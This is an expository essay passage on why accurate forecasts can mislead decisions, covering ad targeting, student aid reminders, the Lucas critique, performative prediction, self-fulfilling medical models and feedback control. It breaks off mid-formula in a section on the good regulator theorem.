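The score is the better guide when λρ is greater than 1. If λ is 2, the estimated effect has a correlation of only 0.45 with the true effect, so any score with a ρ above 0.5 does better. This is the same trade-off between bias and variance, now in choosing people instead of forecasting outcomes. More data improve the effect estimate relative to the score, because the estimate's noise shrinks towards zero, whereas the score's correlation with the true effect cannot rise above ρ.

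Fernández-Loría and Provost compared two models for choosing whom to show an advert, using data on nearly 14 million internet users. The advertising company Criteo had shown the advert to a random 85% of them. A causal tree estimated the advert's effect on each kind of user. An ordinary decision tree predicted who would buy without seeing the advert, and it learned only from the 15% who hadn't seen it. The ordinary tree therefore had less than a sixth as much training data and no information about how anyone responds to adverts. On new users, it was still at least as good as the causal tree at picking out people for whom the advert worked, whatever share of users they targeted.

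A single tree is a fairly crude way to estimate effects, so a better causal method might have closed the gap. The result also doesn't remove the need for experiments. The researchers could compare the two models only because Criteo had randomly chosen who saw the advert, and they say companies should keep running experiments to evaluate their decisions.

### Who is easiest to persuade?

The approach works for advertising because people who are likely to buy also tend to be easier to persuade. Fernández-Loría and Loría compare this to trying to push one of a group of friends into a swimming pool. Someone with only one try should choose a person standing near the edge. Similarly, a nudge changes the decisions of people who are already close to deciding the other way.

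In a standard statistical model of choice, a reminder might add 0.5 to everyone's log-odds of acting, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The reminder would then raise a 5% chance of acting by 3 percentage points, a 20% chance by 9, a 50% chance by 12 and a 95% chance by 2.

If almost nobody will act without a nudge, as with most adverts, the best targets are the people most likely to act. If almost everybody will act anyway, the best targets are the people least likely to, and if the chances range widely, the best targets are those with middling chances. This assumes that the nudge pushes everyone equally hard and in the right direction, but real responses may vary.

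### Reminders about student aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses data that could test these rules. American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 the City University of New York and the organisation ideas42 sent extra texts and emails about this to a random half of 25,167 community college students who hadn't yet renewed. The messages raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

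Athey and colleagues asked what would have happened if the university had reminded only half of the students, chosen by some rule. Because the real reminders went out at random, the students whose treatment happened to match a rule show what that rule would have achieved. The table gives the share of the full benefit that each rule would have kept.

| Which half of the students get reminders | Share of the full benefit |
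|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated by a flexible causal method | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated by a simple model built on the forecast | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most would have been worse than choosing students at random. Some of them had already dropped out, and reminders had less effect on dropouts. The opposite rule, starting with the students most likely to apply, did well, and it beat the flexible causal method when the university could remind a large share of students.

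The best method combined forecasting with a little causal information. The researchers used a flexible model to forecast who would apply without a reminder, and assumed that reminders added the same amount to everyone's log-odds. This meant they had to estimate only one number for their effect, instead of a separate effect for every kind of student. Their rule put students with middling chances of applying first and those with the lowest chances last.

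A forecast therefore contained most of the information needed to target the reminders well, but a university with only the forecast would not have known which students to remind first. Athey and colleagues point out that starting with either the least likely or the most likely students could have seemed sensible beforehand, and that they learned from the experiment which approach worked.

### Customers about to leave

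The evidence from customer retention is less favourable to forecasts. Companies often predict which customers are about to leave and send them a special offer. Ascarza (2018) questioned this practice in *Retention Futility*, using two field experiments. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts, and a membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal letters. Only some customers in each experiment got the offer, so Ascarza could estimate who responded to it.

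Sending offers to customers based on their estimated response, instead of their risk of leaving, would have cut the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*. As in the student aid study, these figures come from comparing hypothetical policies using data from the experiments. In some cases, offers to the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

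Fernández-Loría and Loría note that discounts and rewards often appeal most to customers who already like the company. This weakens the case for the usual practice of targeting customers at risk of leaving. In the pool analogy, those customers are nearest the edge, since most customers stay, but they get the weakest push. Ranking people by the forecast may therefore be a bad way to choose who gets an offer.

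When companies test an offer, they can easily overlook whether they are sending it to the right customers. Fernández-Loría and Provost mention a telecoms company that used forecasts to find customers likely to leave. In a randomised test of offers to these customers, the top-up rate rose by more than 50%. That is good evidence that the offer worked on them. But a test confined to high-risk customers can't show whether the same offers would have kept more people if the company had sent them to others.

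### Asthma and pneumonia

The student aid forecasts came from a control group, so they predicted what students would do without extra reminders. Most records instead describe what happened to people after someone had decided how to treat them.

The best-known example comes from an American research project in the 1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network made the best forecasts. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a logistic regression.

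Another method, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthmatic patients were at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

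Invented figures show how acting on a correct forecast could have killed people in this case. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk is right as long as doctors keep giving them intensive care. If a hospital uses the forecast to send them home, their death rate rises from 5% to 20%. The forecast alone isn't enough to choose their care because that choice changes their risk of death, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain.

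The project's researchers decided the neural network was too risky to use on patients, because it might have learned the asthma pattern and others nobody had noticed. They chose the less accurate logistic regression. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, since asthmatics there would have kept getting intensive care and surviving.

A larger sample might not have helped either. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) sets out the usual conditions for estimating an effect from records. One is that every kind of patient must have some chance of getting each treatment. If doctors send every asthmatic to intensive care, the records contain no asthmatics treated at home, so nobody can learn from them what would happen to such patients. Another condition is that the analyst has measured every confounder. The paper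 describes new neural networks that can estimate effects from a dataset they have never seen, without further training. These save the analyst a lot of work, but the estimates still depend on assumptions of this kind.

Even with complete records, the analyst has to decide which variables to hold fixed. *Are predictive models enough?* illustrates this with a study of whether certain industrial chemicals cause heart disease. The study adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight. But the chemicals may damage the heart by changing those variables, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. A good predictive model can use all four variables, and its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

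### The forecast trap

Better forecasts can lead to worse decisions even when all the models are causal. The ecologist Carl Boettiger showed this in *The Forecast Trap* (2022) with examples from fisheries management, where a manager decides each year how much of the stock the fleet may catch. Boettiger compared simple models of fish population growth and calculated the best catches for each model, assuming it was true. He then used simulations to test how well each model forecast the stock and how well the fishery did using the catches calculated from it.

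Boettiger scored the forecasts on both accuracy and precision, using a rule that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. Managing the fishery with the better-scoring model could still lead to fewer fish and a lower economic yield. He calls this a trap because the manager grows more confident as the chosen model keeps forecasting well, even while the fishery declines.

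An invented fishery shows how this can happen. The table gives the stock the fleet leaves in the sea and how much it regrows before the next season, both in thousands of tonnes.

| Stock left in the sea | True growth | Growth in model 1 | Growth in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

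Model 2's forecasts are more accurate than model 1's in every row. To get the largest catch year after year, the manager should keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and let the fleet catch the growth. Model 2 puts that size at 30, where the fleet will actually catch 8.4 a year. Model 1 puts it at 50, where the fleet will actually catch 10. Choosing the model with the better forecasts therefore reduces the catch by 16% and leaves 40% fewer fish in the sea.

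Model 1 predicts only half the true growth at every size. This hurts its forecast score, which depends on how close the model is to the height of the growth curve, but it doesn't change which size is best, because that depends on where the curve peaks. Similarly, the purchase rate in the advertising example was far from the true effect but put customers in the right order.

Ordinary experience wouldn't correct the mistake. A manager who follows model 2 keeps the stock near 30, where its forecast is wrong by 1.1 and model 1's is wrong by 4.2. The manager never sees how fast a stock of 50 would grow. Feedback doesn't help either, because adjusting the catch after each count only keeps the stock closer to the wrong target. (Model 1 has its own danger, since a manager who set the catch at its forecast of 5 would take only half of what the fishery could sustain.)

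Boettiger's simulations show that the trap can occur, but they don't measure how often real managers fall into it. The trap also depends on every available model being wrong. A model that correctly forecast the stock under every policy would also give the best policy. But a manager usually has forecasts tested under only one policy, and many different models can pass that test.

Boettiger recommends using a wider range of models instead of only the one that forecasts best. In the invented fishery, a manager who took both models seriously might leave a stock of 40. That would give up about 5% of the best possible catch if model 2 were true and 4% if model 1 were. The actual loss would also be 4%, a quarter of the loss from relying only on the model that forecasts better.

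## What happens to a regularity when people act on it?

A regularity in people's behaviour can break down because someone has started to use it. People notice what a government, bank or hospital is doing and may change their behaviour in response, whereas fish breed the same way whatever a fishery manager believes about them. Economists have argued about this problem for decades, partly because forecasts that use little or no theory have done so well in their field.

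### Exchange rates and the random walk

After the major currencies began to float in 1973, economists tried to explain exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates, expected inflation and trade. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of the resulting structural models, which are causal models derived from theory. They compared them mainly with a random walk, which uses today's exchange rate as the forecast for every future date.

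Starting in November 1976, Meese and Rogoff re-estimated each model every month and forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They gave the structural models a large advantage by supplying the actual future interest rates and incomes, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. The table shows typical errors (root mean square, roughly in per cent) from a version of the test that used price levels in place of money supplies. Each structural figure comes from whichever of the three structural models had the smallest error.

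| Value of the dollar against | Random walk, 1 month | Best structural model, 1 month | Random walk, 12 months | Best structural model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Japanese yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| British pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Average of major currencies | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

The random walk also forecast poorly, with a typical error of 18% for the yen after a year. Yet it almost always beat more elaborate surface models, so the result favours simple models more than it favours correlations over causes. Variance in the estimated parameters could explain this, since a random walk has none to estimate. But Meese and Rogoff also took the structural models' coefficients from theory and earlier research, which removes most of that variance, and the models still lost to the random walk at every horizon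 under a year. They suspected that the theories left something out, or that the true relationships had shifted during the 1970s.

Engel, Mark and West (2007), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, object that beating a random walk is too strict a test, because even a correct model should usually have little power to forecast exchange rates. Traders buy and sell currencies with the future in mind, so today's rate already reflects most of what they can foresee, and later changes come mostly from news.

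Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a standard model fits the dollar very well in this century, though it fitted poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. Fitting past data is easier than forecasting, so this doesn't overturn the 1983 result. They attribute the improvement to central banks' adoption of inflation targets. If they are right, a change in policy altered how well the same equation fits the data.

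### Vector autoregressions

In the 1970s many economists forecast whole economies with models of up to hundreds of equations. To separate causes from effects, they had to assume that some variables affected one side of a market and not the other. Sims (1980) called the resulting claims to have identified causes "incredible", but granted that the models were useful for forecasting. Christiano (2012) illustrates the objection with coffee. An economist might assume that bad weather in Brazil affects only the supply of coffee, but buyers who hear about the weather will expect higher prices and stock up, which changes demand too.

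Sims proposed the vector autoregression, a surface model that forecasts each variable from recent values of all of them. With inflation π and unemployment u and one past value of each, it has two equations:

π(t) = a₁ + b₁π(t−1) + c₁u(t−1) + error

u(t) = a₂ + b₂π(t−1) + c₂u(t−1) + error

Forecasters using a vector autoregression don't have to decide in advance which variable is the cause, but they have to estimate many coefficients. With seven variables and four past values of each, there are 203. Forecasters therefore often use a Bayesian version, which pulls the estimates towards plausible starting values, adding some bias to reduce variance.

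Leamer (1985) assumed that these models could forecast well, but questioned the causal conclusions their users drew from them. One was that a rule making the money supply more predictable would have had little effect on the real economy. A good forecasting record doesn't support that conclusion, because it is a claim about an intervention.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas explained why a highly accurate forecasting model can still be useless for choosing a policy. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high.

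Suppose that unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and half a point lower for each point of unexpected inflation:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation has varied a little around 2%, and people have expected 2%. An economist who has no data on expectations fits a line to the record and gets

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

This line forecasts well. It also implies that raising inflation from 2% to 6% would cut unemployment from 6% to 4%. The table shows what happens if the government tries this and later changes its mind.

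| Inflation | Inflation people expect | Unemployment according to the line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 2% | 6% | 6% | 8% |

The policy works until people expect 6% inflation. The gain then disappears, and going back to 2% raises unemployment by two points until expectations fall again.

Lucas's own version concerns output. A firm sees the price of its product rise before it knows what has happened to prices elsewhere. If only its own product has become dearer, producing more is worthwhile, but if all prices have risen together, there is nothing to gain. Since the firm can't tell which has happened, it responds to a fraction of the surprise:

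θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the firm's price relative to others, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is 0.5. If an erratic policy then raises σ² to four times τ², θ falls to 0.2. Trying to exploit the relationship can therefore flatten it as well as shift it.

Adding more past data to the regression may not help. Suppose that inflation has usually moved halfway back towards 2% each year, and that people know this, so that after a year of 4% they expect 3%. The economist now includes last year's inflation and gets an equation that fits the record perfectly:

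unemployment = 6.5 − 0.5 × inflation + 0.25 × last year's inflation

If inflation stays at 6%, this equation gives a lasting fall in unemployment from 6% to 5%. But once people see that inflation is no longer falling back, they will stop expecting it to, and unemployment will return to 6%.

The argument depends on people changing how they form expectations when the policy changes, and they may not. If they expected last year's inflation to continue whatever the government did, a regression that included last year's inflation would correctly show no lasting gain. Economists who doubt the critique's practical importance point out that people rarely know enough about the economy to do better than a simple rule like this.

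Ignoring expectations can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Lucas considered a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Earlier researchers had estimated its effect as if companies believed it was permanent, but a company that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit is usually absent for five years and then available for one, switching it on raises the desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. He thought economists could predict the effects of a stable rule that everybody understood, but not those of improvised measures.

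### Have the relationships really shifted?

Lucas pointed out that forecasters already behaved as if their equations drifted. They kept re-estimating them, rarely used data from before 1947, and adjusted the constant whenever recent forecasts had been too high or too low. In the inflation example, an economist who sees unemployment come in two points above the line can raise the constant from 7 to 9. The new line forecasts well again, but it still wrongly implies that four more points of inflation would cut unemployment by two points. Good short-term forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model can evaluate policies. But Lucas acknowledged that not all drift comes from policy, since new technology also changes how an economy works.

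The history of American inflation fits the critique fairly well. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) reviews research on what changed in the mid-1980s, when the economy became much steadier. Before then, most movements in inflation were persistent, and Federal Reserve staff could forecast it well up to two years ahead. Afterwards, most movements were temporary. Between 1984 and 1999, repeating the latest inflation figure predicted inflation for the year ahead better than either the staff's forecasts or models based on the Phillips curve.

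The relationships therefore shifted a great deal at roughly the time central banks became stricter about inflation. The timing doesn't prove that policy was the cause, because other things changed in those decades too. Engel and Wu's finding about exchange rates has the same weakness, although they offer several kinds of evidence that link the improvement to monetary policy.

### Why successful policy makes inflation hard to forecast

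Many economists responded to Lucas by building dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent how households and firms plan ahead, so that behaviour in the model changes when policy does. Edge and Gürkaynak tested a leading DSGE model on forecasts made between 1992 and 2004, using only the data available on each date. They compared its forecasts with those of a Bayesian vector autoregression and the Federal Reserve's staff.

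The structural model's errors were similar to the others' and often smaller, so using theory did not reduce accuracy here. But all three models made very poor predictions. The table shows the share of the variation in inflation that each accounted for, where 1 is all of it.

| Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
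| Federal Reserve staff | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Always forecasting the period's average inflation would have worked about as well, and often better, although nobody could have known that average in advance.

Edge and Gürkaynak argue that successful policy would produce this result. If a central bank can see that inflation will be too high, it raises interest rates. When it succeeds, the only movements left in inflation are those it could not foresee. Suppose that the pressures a bank can foresee would, on their own, give inflation a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and that independent, unforeseeable shocks would give it one of 0.5. If the bank does nothing, the foreseeable pressures account for 90% of the variance in inflation. If it offsets them exactly, they account for none, much as fuel use need not correlate with indoor temperature in a house with a good thermostat. A forecaster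 who concluded that these pressures do not affect inflation would make large errors if the bank stopped responding to them.

This argument answers one objection to the structural model but gives little reason to believe the model. Edge and Gürkaynak concede that a wrong model, in which inflation is a constant plus random noise, would also imply that nobody can forecast inflation. The argument also doesn't explain every forecasting failure. When they extended the test to 2010, the structural model missed the severity of the recession that followed the financial crisis, and it had no financial sector that could help explain such a crisis.

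### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Lucas wrote about governments, but any widely used forecast can change people's behaviour. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example of the opposite effect, in which a disease forecast alarms a government into acting, so the epidemic is smaller and the forecast looks wrong.

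Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people generate while that model is in use. In Pearl's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of the data given do(use θ), because putting a model into use is an intervention. The usual response to a model that has become inaccurate is to retrain it on recent data. Each new model is then the one that would have predicted best on the data its predecessor helped to create:

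θ(t+1) = the θ′ with the lowest average error on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor for the data that its own use produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic works for loans, though the default rates in this example are unrealistically high. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, A and B. If it forecasts a 50% default risk for everyone, 60% of group A and 40% of group B default. The bank bases its interest rates on its forecasts, so each percentage point it raises or lowers a group's forecast from 50% raises or lowers that group's default rate by 0.3 points.

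The bank first learns to forecast a 60% default rate for group A. It raises A's interest rate, and 63% default. After retraining, it forecasts 63%, but 63.9% default. The forecasts settle at about 64.3%, where they exactly match the default rate. Group B's default rate falls by as much as A's rises, to about 35.7%.

Retraining settles here because each change in the forecast causes a smaller change in defaults. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens generally if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. If the response is too strong, retraining may never settle. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever an app forecasts a jam there and crowd onto it whenever the app forecasts a clear run, an app that learns from yesterday's traffic will be wrong every day.

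*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction (2026)* extends the definition of stability to a mixture of models. In the traffic example, an app that switched at random between forecasts just above and just below 50% could send drivers to the road on half the days. Its forecasts would then be roughly right on average, even though no single forecast is stable.

A stable model may not have the lowest possible error. In the loan example, the bank would minimise its average squared error by forecasting 75% for group A and 25% for group B, although the actual rates would then be 67.5% and 32.5%. These exaggerated forecasts reduce the error from the stable model's 0.230 to 0.225 because they push the two groups' actual rates further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome less uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the lowest-error model must be close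 together when the data respond only weakly to the model's forecasts.

A model with low error can also produce a bad result. At the stable point, group A's default rate is 4.3 points higher than it would be if the bank treated both groups alike, but the bank can tell from its records only that its forecasts are correct. The bank can find the stable point by retraining, without a causal model, but it learns only what happens under models it has already used. To know whether a different model would be better for borrowers, the bank has to know how they would respond to it.

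### Medical forecasts that come true because doctors believe them

The pneumonia forecast for people with asthma would have become wrong if hospitals had acted on it. Some medical forecasts are more dangerous because acting on them makes them look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with advanced cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

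With invented numbers, suppose that there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Alive after six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive after six months when the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

The new policy kills 20 people, but it makes the model appear to improve because it widens the gap between the groups. The share of patient pairs the model ranks correctly, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 71%. The pneumonia network got 86% on the same measure.

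A hospital could also make the opposite mistake and abandon a policy that was saving lives because the model scored worse under it. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, those people will have fewer heart attacks and the model will separate the groups less well.

In the radiotherapy example, comparing forecast and actual survival rates would expose the problem, since the model forecast that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's forecast rates are correct both before and after doctors start using it, then using it made no difference to outcomes. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients whom the treatment didn't affect. The forecast rates of a useful model should therefore become less accurate once doctors use it.

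Retraining, the standard remedy when a model's accuracy slips, would hide the harm again. A model retrained on the new records would forecast 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy from them, and 20% of them would survive. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the hospital would have reached a stable point.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case with two kinds of patient, where doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. Their simulations show that harmful self-fulfilling forecasts don't require extreme treatment effects, but the simulations don't measure how often hospitals use such forecasts. The conditions are realistic, however, because doctors already use scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid burdening patients who seem likely to die anyway.

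*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%, it may exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of these patients would be getting the treatment.

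*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Learning from those patients helps only if there are enough of them, and doctors may have treated them because they looked stronger than the forecast implied. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial that gives the model to some doctors and not others, then compares their patients' survival, whether or not the model's forecasts came true.

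## Can a controller regulate a system it has no model of?

A hospital can retrain its survival model to fit its forecasts to the deaths that occur, but the retraining doesn't prevent any deaths. A thermostat also adjusts to its own results, but it corrects the gap between the room's temperature and the one its owner wants, and it can do this without forecasting anything.

The simplest thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below, say, 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. It works the same way whether the room is cold because of the weather or because someone left a window open. But the temperature keeps swinging between the two limits, and engineers can often keep it steadier by adjusting the heating gradually.

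### Integral control

Let y be the room's temperature, u the heater's setting, and d the temperature the room would have with the heating off. If each unit of the setting adds g degrees, then

y = gu + d

After each reading, the controller corrects its setting in proportion to the error:

u ← u + k(target − y)

The designer chooses the number k. Engineers call this integral control, because the setting is a running total, or integral, of past errors. An error of e raises the setting by ke and the temperature by gke, so the next error is

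e − gke = (1 − gk)e

If g is 2 and k is 0.3, the error falls to 40% of its previous size at each step. The outside conditions, d, don't appear in this formula, so the error shrinks at the same rate in any constant weather. The table shows a room with a target of 20°C and the heating off at the start.

| Corrections so far | Temperature on a mild day (d = 5) | Temperature on a cold day (d = −5) |
|---|---|---|
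| 0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 19.4 |

The setting approaches 7.5 on the mild day and 12.5 on the cold one, although the controller never measures the outdoor temperature.

The owner could instead measure d and calculate the setting from the equation. But if the owner believes that g is 2.5 when it is 2, the calculation gives a setting of 6 on the mild day, and the room stays at 17°C. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, notes that people often imagine controllers work by sensing disturbances and calculating how to offset them. A controller that did only this couldn't correct any disturbance it didn't sense. Some controllers use such calculations to improve their performance, but they also have to sense the variable they control, and they can't control it more accurately than they measure it. For example,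 a thermostat that reads one degree too high will keep the room one degree too cold.

### What the designer still has to know

The error shrinks only if 1 − gk is between −1 and 1, so gk must be between 0 and 2. With k at 0.3, any g between 0 and about 6.7 shrinks the error. If g is 1, the error falls to 70% of its previous size at each step. If g is 5, the controller overshoots each time, but the error still halves.

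But if g is 8, each correction overshoots so far that the error grows by 40%, and the room alternates between too hot and too cold. If g is −2, perhaps because an installer connected a cooler instead of a heater, each correction makes the error 60% larger.

The designer therefore needs to know the sign of g and an upper limit on its size. Someone who is sure that g is positive and no larger than 5 can set k to 0.2, and the error will shrink without overshooting. Black-box causal knowledge usually also includes how much the action changes the outcome, which the designer doesn't need to know. But the sign and the limit are still causal knowledge, since g describes what happens to the room when someone changes the setting. So integral control isn't a counterexample to Cartwright's argument that correlations alone can't identify an effective strategy.

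Delays make the limit tighter. If the controller acts on the previous reading instead of the latest one, gk must be below 1 instead of 2. People who ignore the delay in a shower keep turning up the heat while the hot water is still in the pipe, and then scald themselves. The designer therefore also needs to know roughly how long the action takes to work.

### Friedman's thermostat

The sign of g is hard to infer from records of a well-controlled system. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and later inflation to that of the same room with a reasonably good one. Building on this comparison, the economist Nick Rowe pointed out that in a house with a good thermostat, fuel use closely tracks how cold it is outdoors, while the indoor temperature hardly changes and so correlates with neither.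 Someone who didn't know what a furnace does could conclude from the records that burning fuel doesn't affect the indoor temperature.

Rowe's main example, quoted in Washington Monthly, is a passenger watching a driver keep a steady speed on a hilly road. The accelerator and the road both go up and down, but the speed stays the same, as if neither affected it. The records can be even more misleading with a less skilful driver, who presses the pedal on hills but not quite hard enough, so that the car is slowest when the pedal is furthest down. An engineer who took the sign of g from this correlation would build a cruise control that slowed the car whenever it was too slow.

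Rowe adds that a regression on both the pedal and the slope can't separate their effects, because with a perfect driver the two always move together. He also says that watching an imperfect driver doesn't help. The blog post *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) shows that this second claim is too strong. It describes a house where

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature − cooling + other influences

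cooling = outdoor temperature − target + slips

If the slips are random and unrelated to the other influences, a regression of indoor temperature on outdoor temperature and cooling estimates both effects correctly, because each slip acts as a small accidental experiment. But the better the control, the more records the analyst needs. Suppose the slips have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and the other influences have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. After 100 mornings, the estimated effect of one unit of cooling has a standard error of 0.5 degrees, half the true effect of 1 degree. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 degrees would take 10,000 mornings, or about 27 years.

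Rowe's warning still applies when the variation in the pedal isn't random. A driver who feels a headwind presses the pedal harder, and a passenger who has recorded only the hills sees this happen without the car speeding up. Feedback controllers constantly make such adjustments, because they respond to whatever moves the controlled variable, including influences nobody has recorded.

Henry Farrell, the political scientist who wrote the Washington Monthly article, thinks election campaigns may work the same way. Campaign staff respond to changing conditions, so their efforts often cancel out and seem to have no effect. A tactic associated with defeat may even be the best one available to a candidate who is already losing.

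### Causes that don't correlate with their effects

Many methods for inferring causes from records assume that a cause correlates with its effects, an assumption statisticians call faithfulness. It would fail if a cause affected an outcome in two ways that happened to cancel exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Kennaway argues that control systems routinely violate faithfulness because their function is to cancel the effects of disturbances.

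Kennaway simulated an integral controller that held a variable P at zero against a disturbance D that drifted at random. The controller's output, O, and the disturbance simply added together:

P = O + D

dO/dt = −kP

The table gives the correlations over 1,000 simulated seconds. In these runs, anything smaller than about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero.

| Variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
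|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

The disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable, yet the disturbance and the output correlate almost perfectly. The controlled variable's correlation with each of them is close to zero, even though it has a direct causal link to both.

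A short calculation explains the zeros. By the second equation, P is proportional to the rate at which O changes. Over a period of length T, the average product of O and its rate of change is

(O(T)² − O(0)²) / 2T

If O stays within limits, both this and the correlation shrink towards zero as T grows, so longer records make the causal link harder to see. The correlation between P and D behaves similarly, because O almost exactly mirrors D, which makes P nearly proportional to the rate at which D changes.

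Measuring the disturbance doesn't help much unless the measurement is nearly complete. In another run, Kennaway assumed that an observer could measure 90% of the disturbance's variance and estimate P by adding the measured part to the output. The correlation between this estimate and P was only 0.13, because the controller kept P so steady that the unmeasured part of the disturbance varied much more than P did.

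Experiments can also puzzle someone who doesn't know that a controller is present. A lit candle placed next to a thermostat makes the furnace run less, so the rest of the room gets colder. The thermostat senses only its own temperature, but an investigator might look for a sensor that detects candles. Kennaway recommends using such surprises as clues: if something that should change a variable barely changes it, the investigator should suspect a controller and look for whatever is counteracting the change.

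Moving the controller's target is more informative. When Kennaway varied the target at random, the controlled variable followed it with a correlation of 0.998, and the controlled variable's correlation with the output rose from zero to 0.72. A person who can turn the thermostat's dial can therefore quickly learn what they might never find out from the records alone.

These results depend on the controller responding much faster than the disturbances change, about 100 times faster in the main simulations. Kennaway says such systems are everywhere in the life and social sciences. That is plausible for body temperature, but the simulations can't show how often economies or elections work this way.

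### The good regulator theorem

An integral controller seems to work without a model of the house, but a theorem appears to rule this out. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that anyone designing a regulator has to make a model, and that a brain must too if it is to keep its owner alive efficiently. People still cite the theorem in this strong form. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper about machine consciousness, accepts that regulators need internal models and counts a thermostat as having one of the room's temperature. But a temperature reading isn't a model in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't show what would happen if the heating came on.

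What Conant and Ashby prove is much narrower. In their set-up, the system is in some state s, the regulator takes an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. (By this standard, a thermostat that always kept the room at exactly 50°C would be perfect.) The theorem says that the simplest optimal regulator takes an action that depends only on the state of the system:

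r = h(s)

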